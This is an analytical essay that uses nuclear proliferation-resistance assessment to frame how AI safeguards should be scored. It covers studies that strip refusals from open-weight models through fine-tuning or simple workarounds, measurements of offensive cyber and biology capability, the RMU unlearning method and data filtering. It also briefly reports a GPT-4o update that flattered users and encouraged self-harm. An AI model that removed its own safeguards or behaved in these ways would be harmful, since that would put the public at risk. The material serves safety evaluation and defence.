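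INFCE did rank the remedies. Institutional measures came first, such as international storage of plutonium and a limit on the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, followed by better IAEA safeguards and then technical changes to the fuel cycle. Hanrahan (1980) explains in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, a memo to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that technical measures came last because, although they do a lot to prevent theft, they have only a limited influence on a state that wants a bomb. The institutional measures had risks too, since a reprocessing plant owned by several countries might spread the technology to all of them.

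Governments read these results in light of their existing policies. The United States had put off reprocessing, and its *INFCE Status Report* (1979) counted it as an American loss that INFCE had come "close to saying all fuel cycles are equal". The European Commission, which wanted to keep reprocessing available, thought that INFCE had largely confirmed its position. Sixty-six countries were unlikely to agree to condemn a technology in which some of them had invested, so diplomacy may partly explain the refusal to rank fuel cycles. But there is also a good argument for refusing, because NASAP compared fuel cycles as if everything else were equal, which isn't true of real countries.

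### Opposite answers on reprocessing

Three decades later, scoring methods disagreed over the same issue. In *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), Acton (2009) compared SAPRA's and PR&PP's conclusions about reprocessing. SAPRA's index for the front end of the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment, was comparable to its index for the back end, "with or without reprocessing", whereas PR&PP gave the opposite result.

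Acton suspected that SAPRA's developers were defending a choice they had already made. He attributed the method to Areva, a French company that strongly supported reprocessing, although Areva was only one of its developers. Still, the suspicion is reasonable when organisations with a stake in the answer convene the expert panel. The PR&PP result is harder to explain this way, because the comparison came from an American study for the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a Bush administration programme, at a time when the Department of Energy preferred recycling.

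The National Research Council saw less disagreement in its 2013 review. It found the results of the six methods consistent with each other and with the general expert view that barriers are lowest at enrichment and reprocessing.

Both accounts could be right. Suppose enrichment and reprocessing each score 0.3 and every other step scores higher. The front and back ends of the fuel cycle are then about equally weak. Adding a reprocessing plant does not change the lowest score, but it gives the state a second place to obtain bomb material. An assessor who compares only the lowest scores will rate the two fuel cycles equally, while one who counts the weak steps will prefer the cycle without reprocessing. Using the lowest score avoids the trouble with averages but ignores the number of weak steps.

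### DUPIC and the owner's choice

Acton complained more broadly that the assessments paid too little attention to politics. His best example is DUPIC, a scheme that interested South Korea and Canada. It reuses spent fuel from pressurised water reactors, a common type of light water reactor, in Canadian heavy-water reactors known as CANDUs.

DUPIC looks good on its intrinsic features. Heavy-water reactors normally worry non-proliferation experts, partly because the plutonium in their spent fuel is easier to extract and use in weapons. Feeding them fuel that has already spent a long time in another reactor makes the resulting plutonium less attractive for weapons. The recycling plant is also hard to misuse, because it grinds up the spent fuel instead of dissolving it as conventional reprocessing does. Dissolving the fuel makes the plutonium much easier to separate.

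However, a CANDU also runs on natural uranium. A government that had bought one for DUPIC could change the fuel, and the reactor would again produce the more attractive plutonium. The change would be legal, and the government could justify it by saying that natural uranium was cheaper or that its DUPIC plant needed repairs. Canada hoped that DUPIC would revive sales of its reactors, which would give more states this option. Acton concluded that the scheme could lower the barriers to proliferation overall.

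The intrinsic barrier therefore depends on an extrinsic one, the owner's promise to keep using recycled fuel. An assessor would need to score the reactor twice, once with recycled fuel and once with natural uranium. The difference between the scores would measure how much protection the promise adds, and Acton thought buyers were unlikely to make that promise. Inspectors would probably notice a switch to natural uranium, but the switch would be lawful, so other countries would have little reason to respond.

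Other designs have the same weakness. A fast breeder reactor makes high-quality plutonium in a "blanket" of uranium around its core. Some designers proposed reprocessing the blanket and core together, which would mix the high-quality plutonium with lower-quality plutonium, but an owner could still process them separately. Another proposal was to add americium-241 to fresh fuel so that the plutonium it produces is harder to use in a weapon. For this to work, every foreign supplier would have to sell only the treated fuel, and every state with its own fuel plant would have to refrain from making the ordinary kind. Fuel companies would resist, because americium's gamma radiation makes the fuel awkward to handle.

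*Proliferation Resistance* (Pilat, 2009) traces the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. The report proposed "denaturing" uranium and plutonium so that they would work in reactors but not readily in bombs, though it admitted that a country with enough engineering skill could reverse the process. In Pilat's view, such hopes have returned repeatedly "with little practical consequence".

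### Experts, uncertainty and adversaries who adapt

The 2013 review found that all six methods depended on expert judgement and handled it badly. None included an explanation of how the experts had been chosen, and most lacked a description of how the assessors had collected their opinions. Two used surveys or questionnaires. The National Research Council preferred the procedure of American nuclear and environmental regulators, in which a discussion leader makes each expert explain a rating in front of the others. The experts can then find out whether they have understood the question in the same way, and change their minds. The group behind PR&PP had itself conceded that informal methods often give "demonstrably biased or otherwise flawed answers".

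Even the measured inputs involved judgement. A common rule treats nuclear material as self-protecting, meaning dangerous enough to deter a thief, if its radiation reaches 100 rem per hour at a distance of one metre. Other experts thought the threshold should be 500, so two experts could agree that fuel gives off 300 rem per hour and still disagree about whether it is self-protecting. A careful assessment would reflect such disagreements by giving the final score as a range. None of the six methods did so in practice, and only SAPRA and the Japanese method reported how their results changed when some of the inputs did.

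The assessments also went out of date. Fuel cycles under study might be 20 or 30 years from use, so nobody could know which country would build them or how the pipes would run between processes. The National Academies gave the pipes as an example of a detail that can make diversion much easier. Radioactive decay rates can be predicted that far ahead, but the extrinsic half of the assessment was mostly assumption.

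A more basic difficulty is that proliferators respond to barriers. Some analysts have tried to move from resistance to risk with three quantities: the probability *L* that a state chooses a particular route to a weapon, the probability *P* that it succeeds, and the consequences *C*. If the three are multiplied, the total over all routes is:

risk = *L*₁*P*₁*C*₁ + *L*₂*P*₂*C*₂ + …

Suppose a state has two routes with chances of success of 0.2 and 0.1, and is certain to try the first. A new barrier cuts the first chance to 0.02. If the analyst leaves *L* unchanged, the risk falls by 90%. But if the state switches to the second route, the risk falls only by half. A determined state may also invent a route that is not in the sum.

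Better data might show how states choose, but few states have tried to build a bomb, and those that have worked mostly in secret. The National Academies found plenty of research on modelling adaptive adversaries but no evidence that the models had worked in real applications. They advised leaving the models out of the assessments until such evidence existed.

### Why officials seldom used the results

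The National Research Council asked its sponsors and many officials for cases in which one of these methods had influenced a government decision. It received two, both involving PR&PP. In the first, the American study for the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership compared several future fuel cycles but did not name a preferred one. A parallel environmental study stated that the Department of Energy preferred to recycle.

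The second case concerned pyroprocessing, which uses molten salt and an electric current to separate plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. South Korea wanted to use it on fuel of American origin. The United States had at first decided that pyroprocessing was acceptable and did not count as reprocessing. A later PR&PP analysis found that, measured against the once-through cycle, pyroprocessing was hardly more resistant to proliferation than the standard reprocessing method. American officials used this finding, among others, to justify a change of policy, which South Korea contested. The assessment does seem to have mattered in this case, perhaps because it addressed one technology and a decision that someone had to make.

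Officials gave several reasons for avoiding the methods. They did not want to rely on a single combined figure or find that a framework had in effect determined their decision. They worried that people would take "proliferation-resistant" to mean "proliferation-proof", and they said the assessments had revealed no problems they did not already know about. The objection to single figures is easy to meet, since none of the methods has to produce one. The complaint that the assessments found no new problems is more serious, and it led the National Academies to oppose a new or larger research programme on the methods.

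Instead, officials usually assembled a team of specialists for each question, often with help from intelligence agencies. These teams could consider a particular country's motives and abilities, which the frameworks left out. Officials also used checklists. For example, every American nuclear cooperation agreement has nine requirements that an official assessment must address.

There is still a reasonable case for the frameworks. They make analysts go through a fuel cycle step by step and consider possibilities they might otherwise miss. They can show where barriers are lowest and inspections would help most, and they give engineers in different countries a common vocabulary. Elsewhere in the American government, the State Department used a similar tool to decide which countries to work with on nuclear, chemical and biological security, and the Department of Homeland Security used another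 to plan its network for detecting nuclear material. According to the National Research Council, officials in these cases took part in the analysis and did not treat the results as binding.

### Inputs that depend on one another

Some of the developers had reached similar conclusions earlier. *Strengthening the Foundations of Proliferation Assessment Tools* (Cleary, Rexroth and colleagues, 2007) brought together people from Sandia, Areva and Texas A&M, which had all worked on scoring methods. They thought what analysts learn while applying a method matters more than the final number. They attributed the scores' limited success largely to the inputs, which mixed measurements with opinions and often depended on one another.

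Radiation shows why dependence between barriers matters. It makes spent fuel hard to handle, hard to transport and easy to detect. If a method has ten equally weighted barriers and spent fuel gets full marks on these three because of its radiation, one physical property contributes 30% of the maximum score. A proliferator with a good shielded cask could weaken all three barriers at once. A stronger intrinsic barrier can also weaken an extrinsic one. Pilat points out that strong radiation interferes with the measurements inspectors use to account for material, but a method that scores the two barriers separately will record only the improvement in the intrinsic one.

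Cleary and colleagues tried to break each stage of bomb-making into directly measurable inputs, then mapped which inputs affected more than one barrier. They asked whether each input could be quantified, whether the list was complete, where the information would come from, and how relationships between inputs would change the result. They wanted outsiders to be able to check an assessment, see where it relied on opinion, and test what happened when an input was missing.

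Outside assessors usually cannot judge how well IAEA safeguards work at a particular plant, because the details are confidential between the agency and the host country. The group also thought that the tools were better suited to engineering questions, such as choosing between two plant layouts, than to political ones, such as deciding whether to sell a reactor to a particular government.

### The IAEA drops the scale

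The IAEA eventually moved away from scoring. In 2012 it began the PROSA (Proliferation Resistance and Safeguardability Assessment) project to simplify its own method, and it published the results in 2021. PROSA reduces the method's five requirements to three. The state's legal commitments must give credible assurance of peaceful use, inspectors must be able to detect diversion or misuse effectively and at reasonable cost, and a combination of intrinsic and extrinsic barriers must cover every plausible way of diverting material. The assessor finishes with a list of strengths, weaknesses and gaps.

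PROSA's developers did not intend to create a numerical scale for weighing intrinsic features against extrinsic measures, and left the balance to the assessor's judgement. An earlier IAEA project, which included work on DUPIC, had concluded that the robustness of a set of barriers depends on whether the whole set allows inspectors to meet their objectives, not simply on how many barriers there are or how good each one is.

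PROSA also deals with missing barriers better than an average does. Under PROSA, a country without the Additional Protocol has a significant gap, however unattractive its fuel may be to a bomb-maker. Its weakness is that it is designed for states to assess themselves. Acton had called for a common, unbiased method and thought the IAEA was the natural body to lead the work, but he doubted that it could, because it never criticises its members' choice of fuel cycle. Self-assessment does not solve that problem. The trial of PROSA was also small, because a Korean research institute applied it only to the conceptual design of one fuel plant, not to a whole national system.

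### Tests for a score of AI barriers

Anyone who scores the barriers around an AI model should identify whose choice keeps each barrier in place. The refusals in an open-weight model resemble the recycled fuel in a CANDU reactor because they work only while the person who has the model leaves them alone. A licence that forbids removing them still relies on that person to comply. A fair assessment would score the model both with and without its refusals.

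The score should also come with the raters' names, an explanation of how they reached their ratings and a disclosure of what they stand to gain. A developer that wants to release a model has much the same conflict of interest as Areva had with reprocessing. Publishing the separate ratings would let outsiders recalculate the score with different weights. If weights that the experts consider reasonable reverse the order of two models, the score cannot justify choosing between them. Some details of how developers secure model weights have to stay secret, as the details of IAEA safeguards do, and an independent assessor with access would have to judge those.

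Double counting is as easy with software as with radiation. If a developer trains both a model's refusals and a separate classifier on the same list of known jailbreaks, good results on that list are weak evidence that there are two barriers. Adding the two layers together in a score assumes that they don't fail together, which should be measured instead.

AI assessors have a large advantage over nuclear assessors because they can collect more data. Nobody can run a hundred trial weapons programmes, but a developer can pay a hundred people to attack a model and count how many succeed. The result applies only to those attackers, with their skills and budgets, at that time. Other attackers will learn from failures and look for another route, so assessors need to date the score and plan to repeat the tests.

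Finally, an assessment should start from a decision, such as whether to release a model's weights or where to spend the next part of a security budget. A table showing which attackers can get past which barriers would help with both decisions, even without a ranking, while a combined score of 0.75 is not much help.

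## Refusal training when the weights are public

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The licence lets users modify them, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had trained both to refuse harmful requests. It also published a study of what an attacker could do with the larger model after removing the refusals, so the release is a good case for judging how much protection an intrinsic barrier gives when the weights are public.

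### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Refusal training comes later, when the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant.

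Refusal training usually begins by teaching the model to imitate example answers. The developer collects harmful requests and pairs each with a suitable answer, such as a polite statement that the model won't help make a pathogen more infectious. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to give those answers. The developer also includes harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse too much.

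No list of examples covers every request, so the next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, a person or another model scores them, and the computer adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely. A common version of this training maximises the average value of:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*))

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the answer and *r* is the answer's score. *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and *π*₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability before this stage. The second term penalizes drift from the earlier model, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty makes the model less likely to score well in some useless way, such as by refusing everything.

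The formula doesn't reward removing information from the model. Suppose a model used to answer a question about growing a dangerous microbe with correct instructions 95% of the time, and after training it refuses 99% of the time. Its score is the same whether the instructions are gone from its weights or it just doesn't output them. The drift penalty favours whichever solution changes the model's other answers less, and removing information about microbiology would also worsen its answers to harmless questions on the subject. Training therefore tends to change the model's answers while leaving most of the information in its weights.

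For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a variant called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the company's written safety policies and reasons about them before answering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows that the refusals were good but uneven before anyone had tampered with the models. On the company's standard test, the larger model gave no unsafe answers to requests about violent crime. When testers added known jailbreaks to harmful requests, it still avoided unsafe answers at least 97.9% of the time in every category. In longer conversations that were closer to real use, it avoided them 81.7% of the time for violent wrongdoing and 69.2% of the time for non-violent wrongdoing.

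### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. They fine-tuned a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

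The researchers first removed the refusals, using the same general kind of reinforcement learning that had helped create them. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

The researchers then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. They compared the resulting model with human experts on four tests.

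| Test | What it covers | Expert benchmark | gpt-oss-120b after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | Five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the benchmark |
| Tacit knowledge | Details that are obscure to people outside the field | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the benchmark |
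| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the benchmark |

The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer. OpenAI found that versions with their refusals removed could bring together relevant information on all five stages, even without the extra biology training. Some of that information may have come from the web, which these versions could browse, rather than from the weights. Either way, the model had a substantial ability that its score of zero did not reflect. The other tests consist mostly of harmless questions about laboratory work, which the released model answered normally.

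In cybersecurity, removing the refusals made no difference, because the original model had never refused any of the tasks. Most were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. After the researchers trained the model on 264 of these puzzles, its score on a separate, professional-level set rose by less than the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, it scored 0% without hints, as did every other model in the comparison.

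Wallace and colleagues also asked whether repeated attempts could make up for the model's lack of skill. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

### The case for releasing it

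In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's threshold for concern, "High" capability, when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's hosted model o3 was below that level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three biology tests in the table. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. The fine-tuned model's average on these was similar to o3's and about 3 to 5 points higher than that of DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Two newer Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, were competitive with the fine-tuned model on biology. An internal OpenAI group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field.

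The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, so the comparison was uneven. The other models could be more dangerous after fine-tuning than their scores suggest, which would make the extra risk from gpt-oss smaller. The estimate for gpt-oss could also be too low, because the training sets were small and an attacker might gain something by restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

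OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, as Areva did with reprocessing, because it was assessing a product it wanted to release. It brought in three outside reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. It also published separate results for each test, so readers can use them to question the overall judgement.

The case for release assumed that refusal training offers no protection against a skilled attacker. It rested on the model's limited abilities and on other models being nearly as good, and neither is a lasting protection. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability without any one of them adding much. They recommended that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

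### How little it takes to remove refusals

Removing a model's refusals costs far less than the millions of dollars OpenAI imagined its attacker having. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), an early warning, was written after Meta had released its Llama models and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. It reported that fine-tuning can undermine a model's safety training, and that even harmless data does some damage. A company could therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident while training it for customer service. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) summarises later findings that a handful of harmful examples can be enough to remove refusals, and that the quickest methods take minutes on consumer hardware.

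In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights each, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They put harmful requests to the altered models and scored the answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

A model that complies with every request is of little use to an attacker if it has lost its knowledge, so the researchers counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general knowledge test. Without this condition, the version of one model that looked most harmful had a knowledge score of 18%, down from 59% in the original.

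All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence, those scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models don't seem to be more resistant, although the evidence on them is preliminary. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93. The scores measure how convincing an answer is, not whether it would work, so they are better evidence that a model has stopped refusing than that it has become dangerous.

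The 21 models included five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The best of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by only 0.12, and it cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked it. Another, CRL, preserved the model's knowledge, but its worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

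Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. They had more success against a weakened attack, limited to 64 steps of training on data that was only 2% harmful. Booster, a defence they tuned against this attack, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they had tuned brought any model's score below 0.82. A defence that works only when the attacker stops training early has little tamper resistance, because nobody can force a person who has downloaded a model to stop.

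This may explain why published claims about defences against fine-tuning have been too optimistic. Hossain and colleagues note that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best ones last several hundred. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome.

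Russinovich instead accepted that attackers will remove the refusals, and trained models to behave normally until that happens and then to give fluent answers with a fatal flaw. Seven of the eight models tested met the standard Russinovich had set in advance. In those seven, 51–90% of the answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, between 27 and 84 percentage points more than in undefended models. An attacker who can't check the answers has no easy way to tell which ones are wrong.

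The protection is incomplete because the model still gives some correct answers, and an attacker can ask repeatedly and compare the results. On one model, this attack recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the hazardous prompts, and the protection was considerably weaker on some others. The method also fails if the developer has already published an unprotected version of the model. Still, unlike an ordinary refusal, it leaves the attacker with some work to do after the tampering succeeds.

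### Refusals in the leading open models of 2026

Open-weight models have become much more capable since gpt-oss. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates a Chinese model released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and tested its refusals without altering the weights.

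GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. Public jailbreaks didn't help much and often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved developing working attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Those tasks had no openly malicious framing. Like gpt-oss on its puzzles, the model seems to refuse based on how a request looks, and offensive security work often looks the same as legitimate testing.

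CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The American models ran with their providers' safeguards on, including classifiers where the developer used them, while GLM-5.2 ran alone, as it would on a private server. The comparison fairly reflects what users of each model would face, but the American models' lower answer rate may come partly from extrinsic barriers rather than refusal training.

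Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested it and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. They also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

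The simulated network had no active defenders, and it differs from the five on which gpt-oss scored zero, so the results are not directly comparable. OpenAI could argue for releasing gpt-oss by pointing out that the model failed at complete cyber operations whether or not it refused. The results still suggest that this argument is becoming harder to repeat, since the developer of Kimi K3 could not make it.

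A high refusal rate can also make a model's safeguards look stronger than they are. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that a later Kimi model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a simple workaround that left the weights unchanged, it complied with up to 99.4%.

### Casual users and hosted models

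Defenders of refusal training can reply that most people who ask for something harmful are not determined attackers. Someone who types a dangerous question into an app on impulse will usually get a refusal, and may then give up. The 0.3% figure supports this, as do OpenAI's results for gpt-oss. Refusals also mean that a business building on an open-weight model doesn't need to write all its own protections.

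However, casual users no longer have to remove the refusals themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and Russinovich found that altered copies of almost every popular model appear within days of its release. Refusals probably still deter people who use an app someone else has set up, but they do little to stop anyone willing to spend an evening looking for an altered copy. None of these studies counted the people who gave up after a refusal, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

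The reply is stronger for hosted models. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) describes a dilemma for open-weight models. Developers want a model whose behaviour is easy to shape, so that they can teach it to refuse, but such a model is also easy for an attacker to shape. Withholding the weights is currently the only widely used way to give developers this control without also giving it to attackers. Users of a hosted model can still try jailbreaks, but they can't edit the model, and the provider can watch for misuse and fix weaknesses.

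In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do this for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, because people have downloaded the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, that model had more than 3 million downloads a month from one website.

Yet the refusals of a hosted model last only because extrinsic barriers protect them. If someone steals the weights, the refusals become as easy to remove as those of gpt-oss. If the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, customers regain some ability to change the model, and Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can design training data to evade the provider's checks.

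Refusal training is therefore intrinsic mainly in the sense that it travels with the weights, as radiation travels with spent fuel. The first attacker may need only a few minutes to get past it, and later ones may only have to download the altered copy. For an open-weight model, an assessor should count refusals as a modest deterrent to casual misuse and give them no credit against anyone willing to look for an altered copy. The danger from such a person depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing.

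## Removing dangerous knowledge by unlearning or data filtering

Because refusals are easy to remove, a developer who plans to publish a model's weights has good reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of them. The developer can either filter that knowledge out of the training data or use unlearning to remove it from a trained model. Unlearning is much cheaper because it doesn't require training a new model, but experiments since 2025 have mostly found filtering harder to undo. In October 2026, a group of researchers disputed what those experiments show.

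### Testing for dangerous knowledge

A public test of dangerous knowledge could teach attackers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, avoided this by asking about related knowledge. Their test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Experts wrote questions about things attackers would need to learn before they could build a weapon, or that are close to the dangerous material. Some concern viral vectors, for example, which medical researchers use in gene therapy.

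Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model may know many facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge when somebody has altered the model to produce it. The knowledge may still be in the weights, and a little fine-tuning could bring it back. Middling scores can also mislead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. For their own experiments, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

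### How RMU scrambles a model's knowledge

Along with the test, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token in a series of stages. Each stage represents the token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next stage takes as input. RMU disrupts the activations for hazardous text and preserves them for ordinary text.

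1. Collect hazardous text and ordinary text. For biology, the hazardous text was research papers related to the test questions. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia.
2. Keep an unchanged copy of the model for comparison.
3. Pick a random direction *u*, which is a list of random numbers as long as the activations. It stays the same throughout.
4. Feed hazardous text to the model and measure how far its activations at one chosen stage are from *cu*, where *c* is a number that sets how large the scrambled activations should be.
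5. Feed ordinary text to both copies and measure how far apart their activations are.
6. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce both distances, and repeat.

In symbols, training minimises the sum of a forget loss and a retain loss:

forget loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *cu*‖² over the tokens *t* of the hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* of the ordinary text

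total loss = forget loss + *w* × retain loss

Here *h*(*t*) is the altered model's activations, *h*₀(*t*) is the unchanged copy's activations, and *w* is the weight given to preserving ordinary abilities. The forget loss pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless values, so the later stages receive little information that distinguishes one virus from another. The activations also become unusually large, which makes them hard for the later stages to process.

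RMU cut the biology score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, Zephyr lost only one point. Three older unlearning methods left the biology score at 43.8% or higher and lowered the MMLU score by 6.9 to 17.4 points. The results were similar on a model with 34 billion weights, whose biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%.

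Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the right answers off the model's activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks got an answer out of the original 34-billion-weight model in fewer than 50 steps, but after RMU it produced gibberish even with 2,500 steps. The jailbreak test used only one prompt from each field, but together the results suggest that RMU does more than train a model to withhold answers.

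RMU adjusts the weights of only three of a model's layers. The other layers keep what they learned, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model may only have to repair those three. Li and colleagues conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They recommended unlearning mainly for hosted models, whose users can't access the weights.

### Training a model that never learned

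O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had filtered out material related to biological threats.

The filter first checked each training document against a list of key terms, which another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subjects of the biology test. Documents containing at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, which judged from the whole text whether to remove them. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough listed terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main training data and 9.36% from the final phase, which concentrates on high-quality and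 specialist text.

Before any tampering, filtering was about as good as the best unlearning-type methods. It was compared with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that trains a model until hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering lowered them slightly more on the version without visible options, where filtered models scored no better than chance.

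O'Brien and colleagues reported that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the unlearning-type defences. The attack used 305 million tokens of text on biothreat-related subjects and ran for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, which took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. The filtered models were still resisting at the end. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' biothreat scores did not change. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own documents could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

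Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge. But the knowledge tests left out virology and medical genetics, because these overlap too much with what the filter was meant to remove, so they don't measure how much less useful the model would be to a virologist.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another model, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing the answer to each. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but no tested combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

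How much this matters depends on who finds the text. The model adds little if a person already has the right passage and can read it, but it could add more if it searches the web by itself. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that a model without knowledge of a field may also search it less well, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

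The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods by having another model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixing the altered papers into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test.

These were weak models even for 2025. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the biology test, and a larger model might learn the same knowledge from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. Results elsewhere are mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss and has failed to give lasting protection for some niche scientific topics. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they removed it, so it is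 hard to tell whether a failure is due to a poor filter or to the approach itself.

### Filtering token by token

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text when only one sentence is dangerous, and it misses dangerous sentences in documents that look harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring field to preserve.

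A small classifier marked each medical token in the training text. In one version, called loss masking, the model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, called removal, a blank marker replaced them. Removal makes some sentences hard to follow, but the model never sees the medical content.

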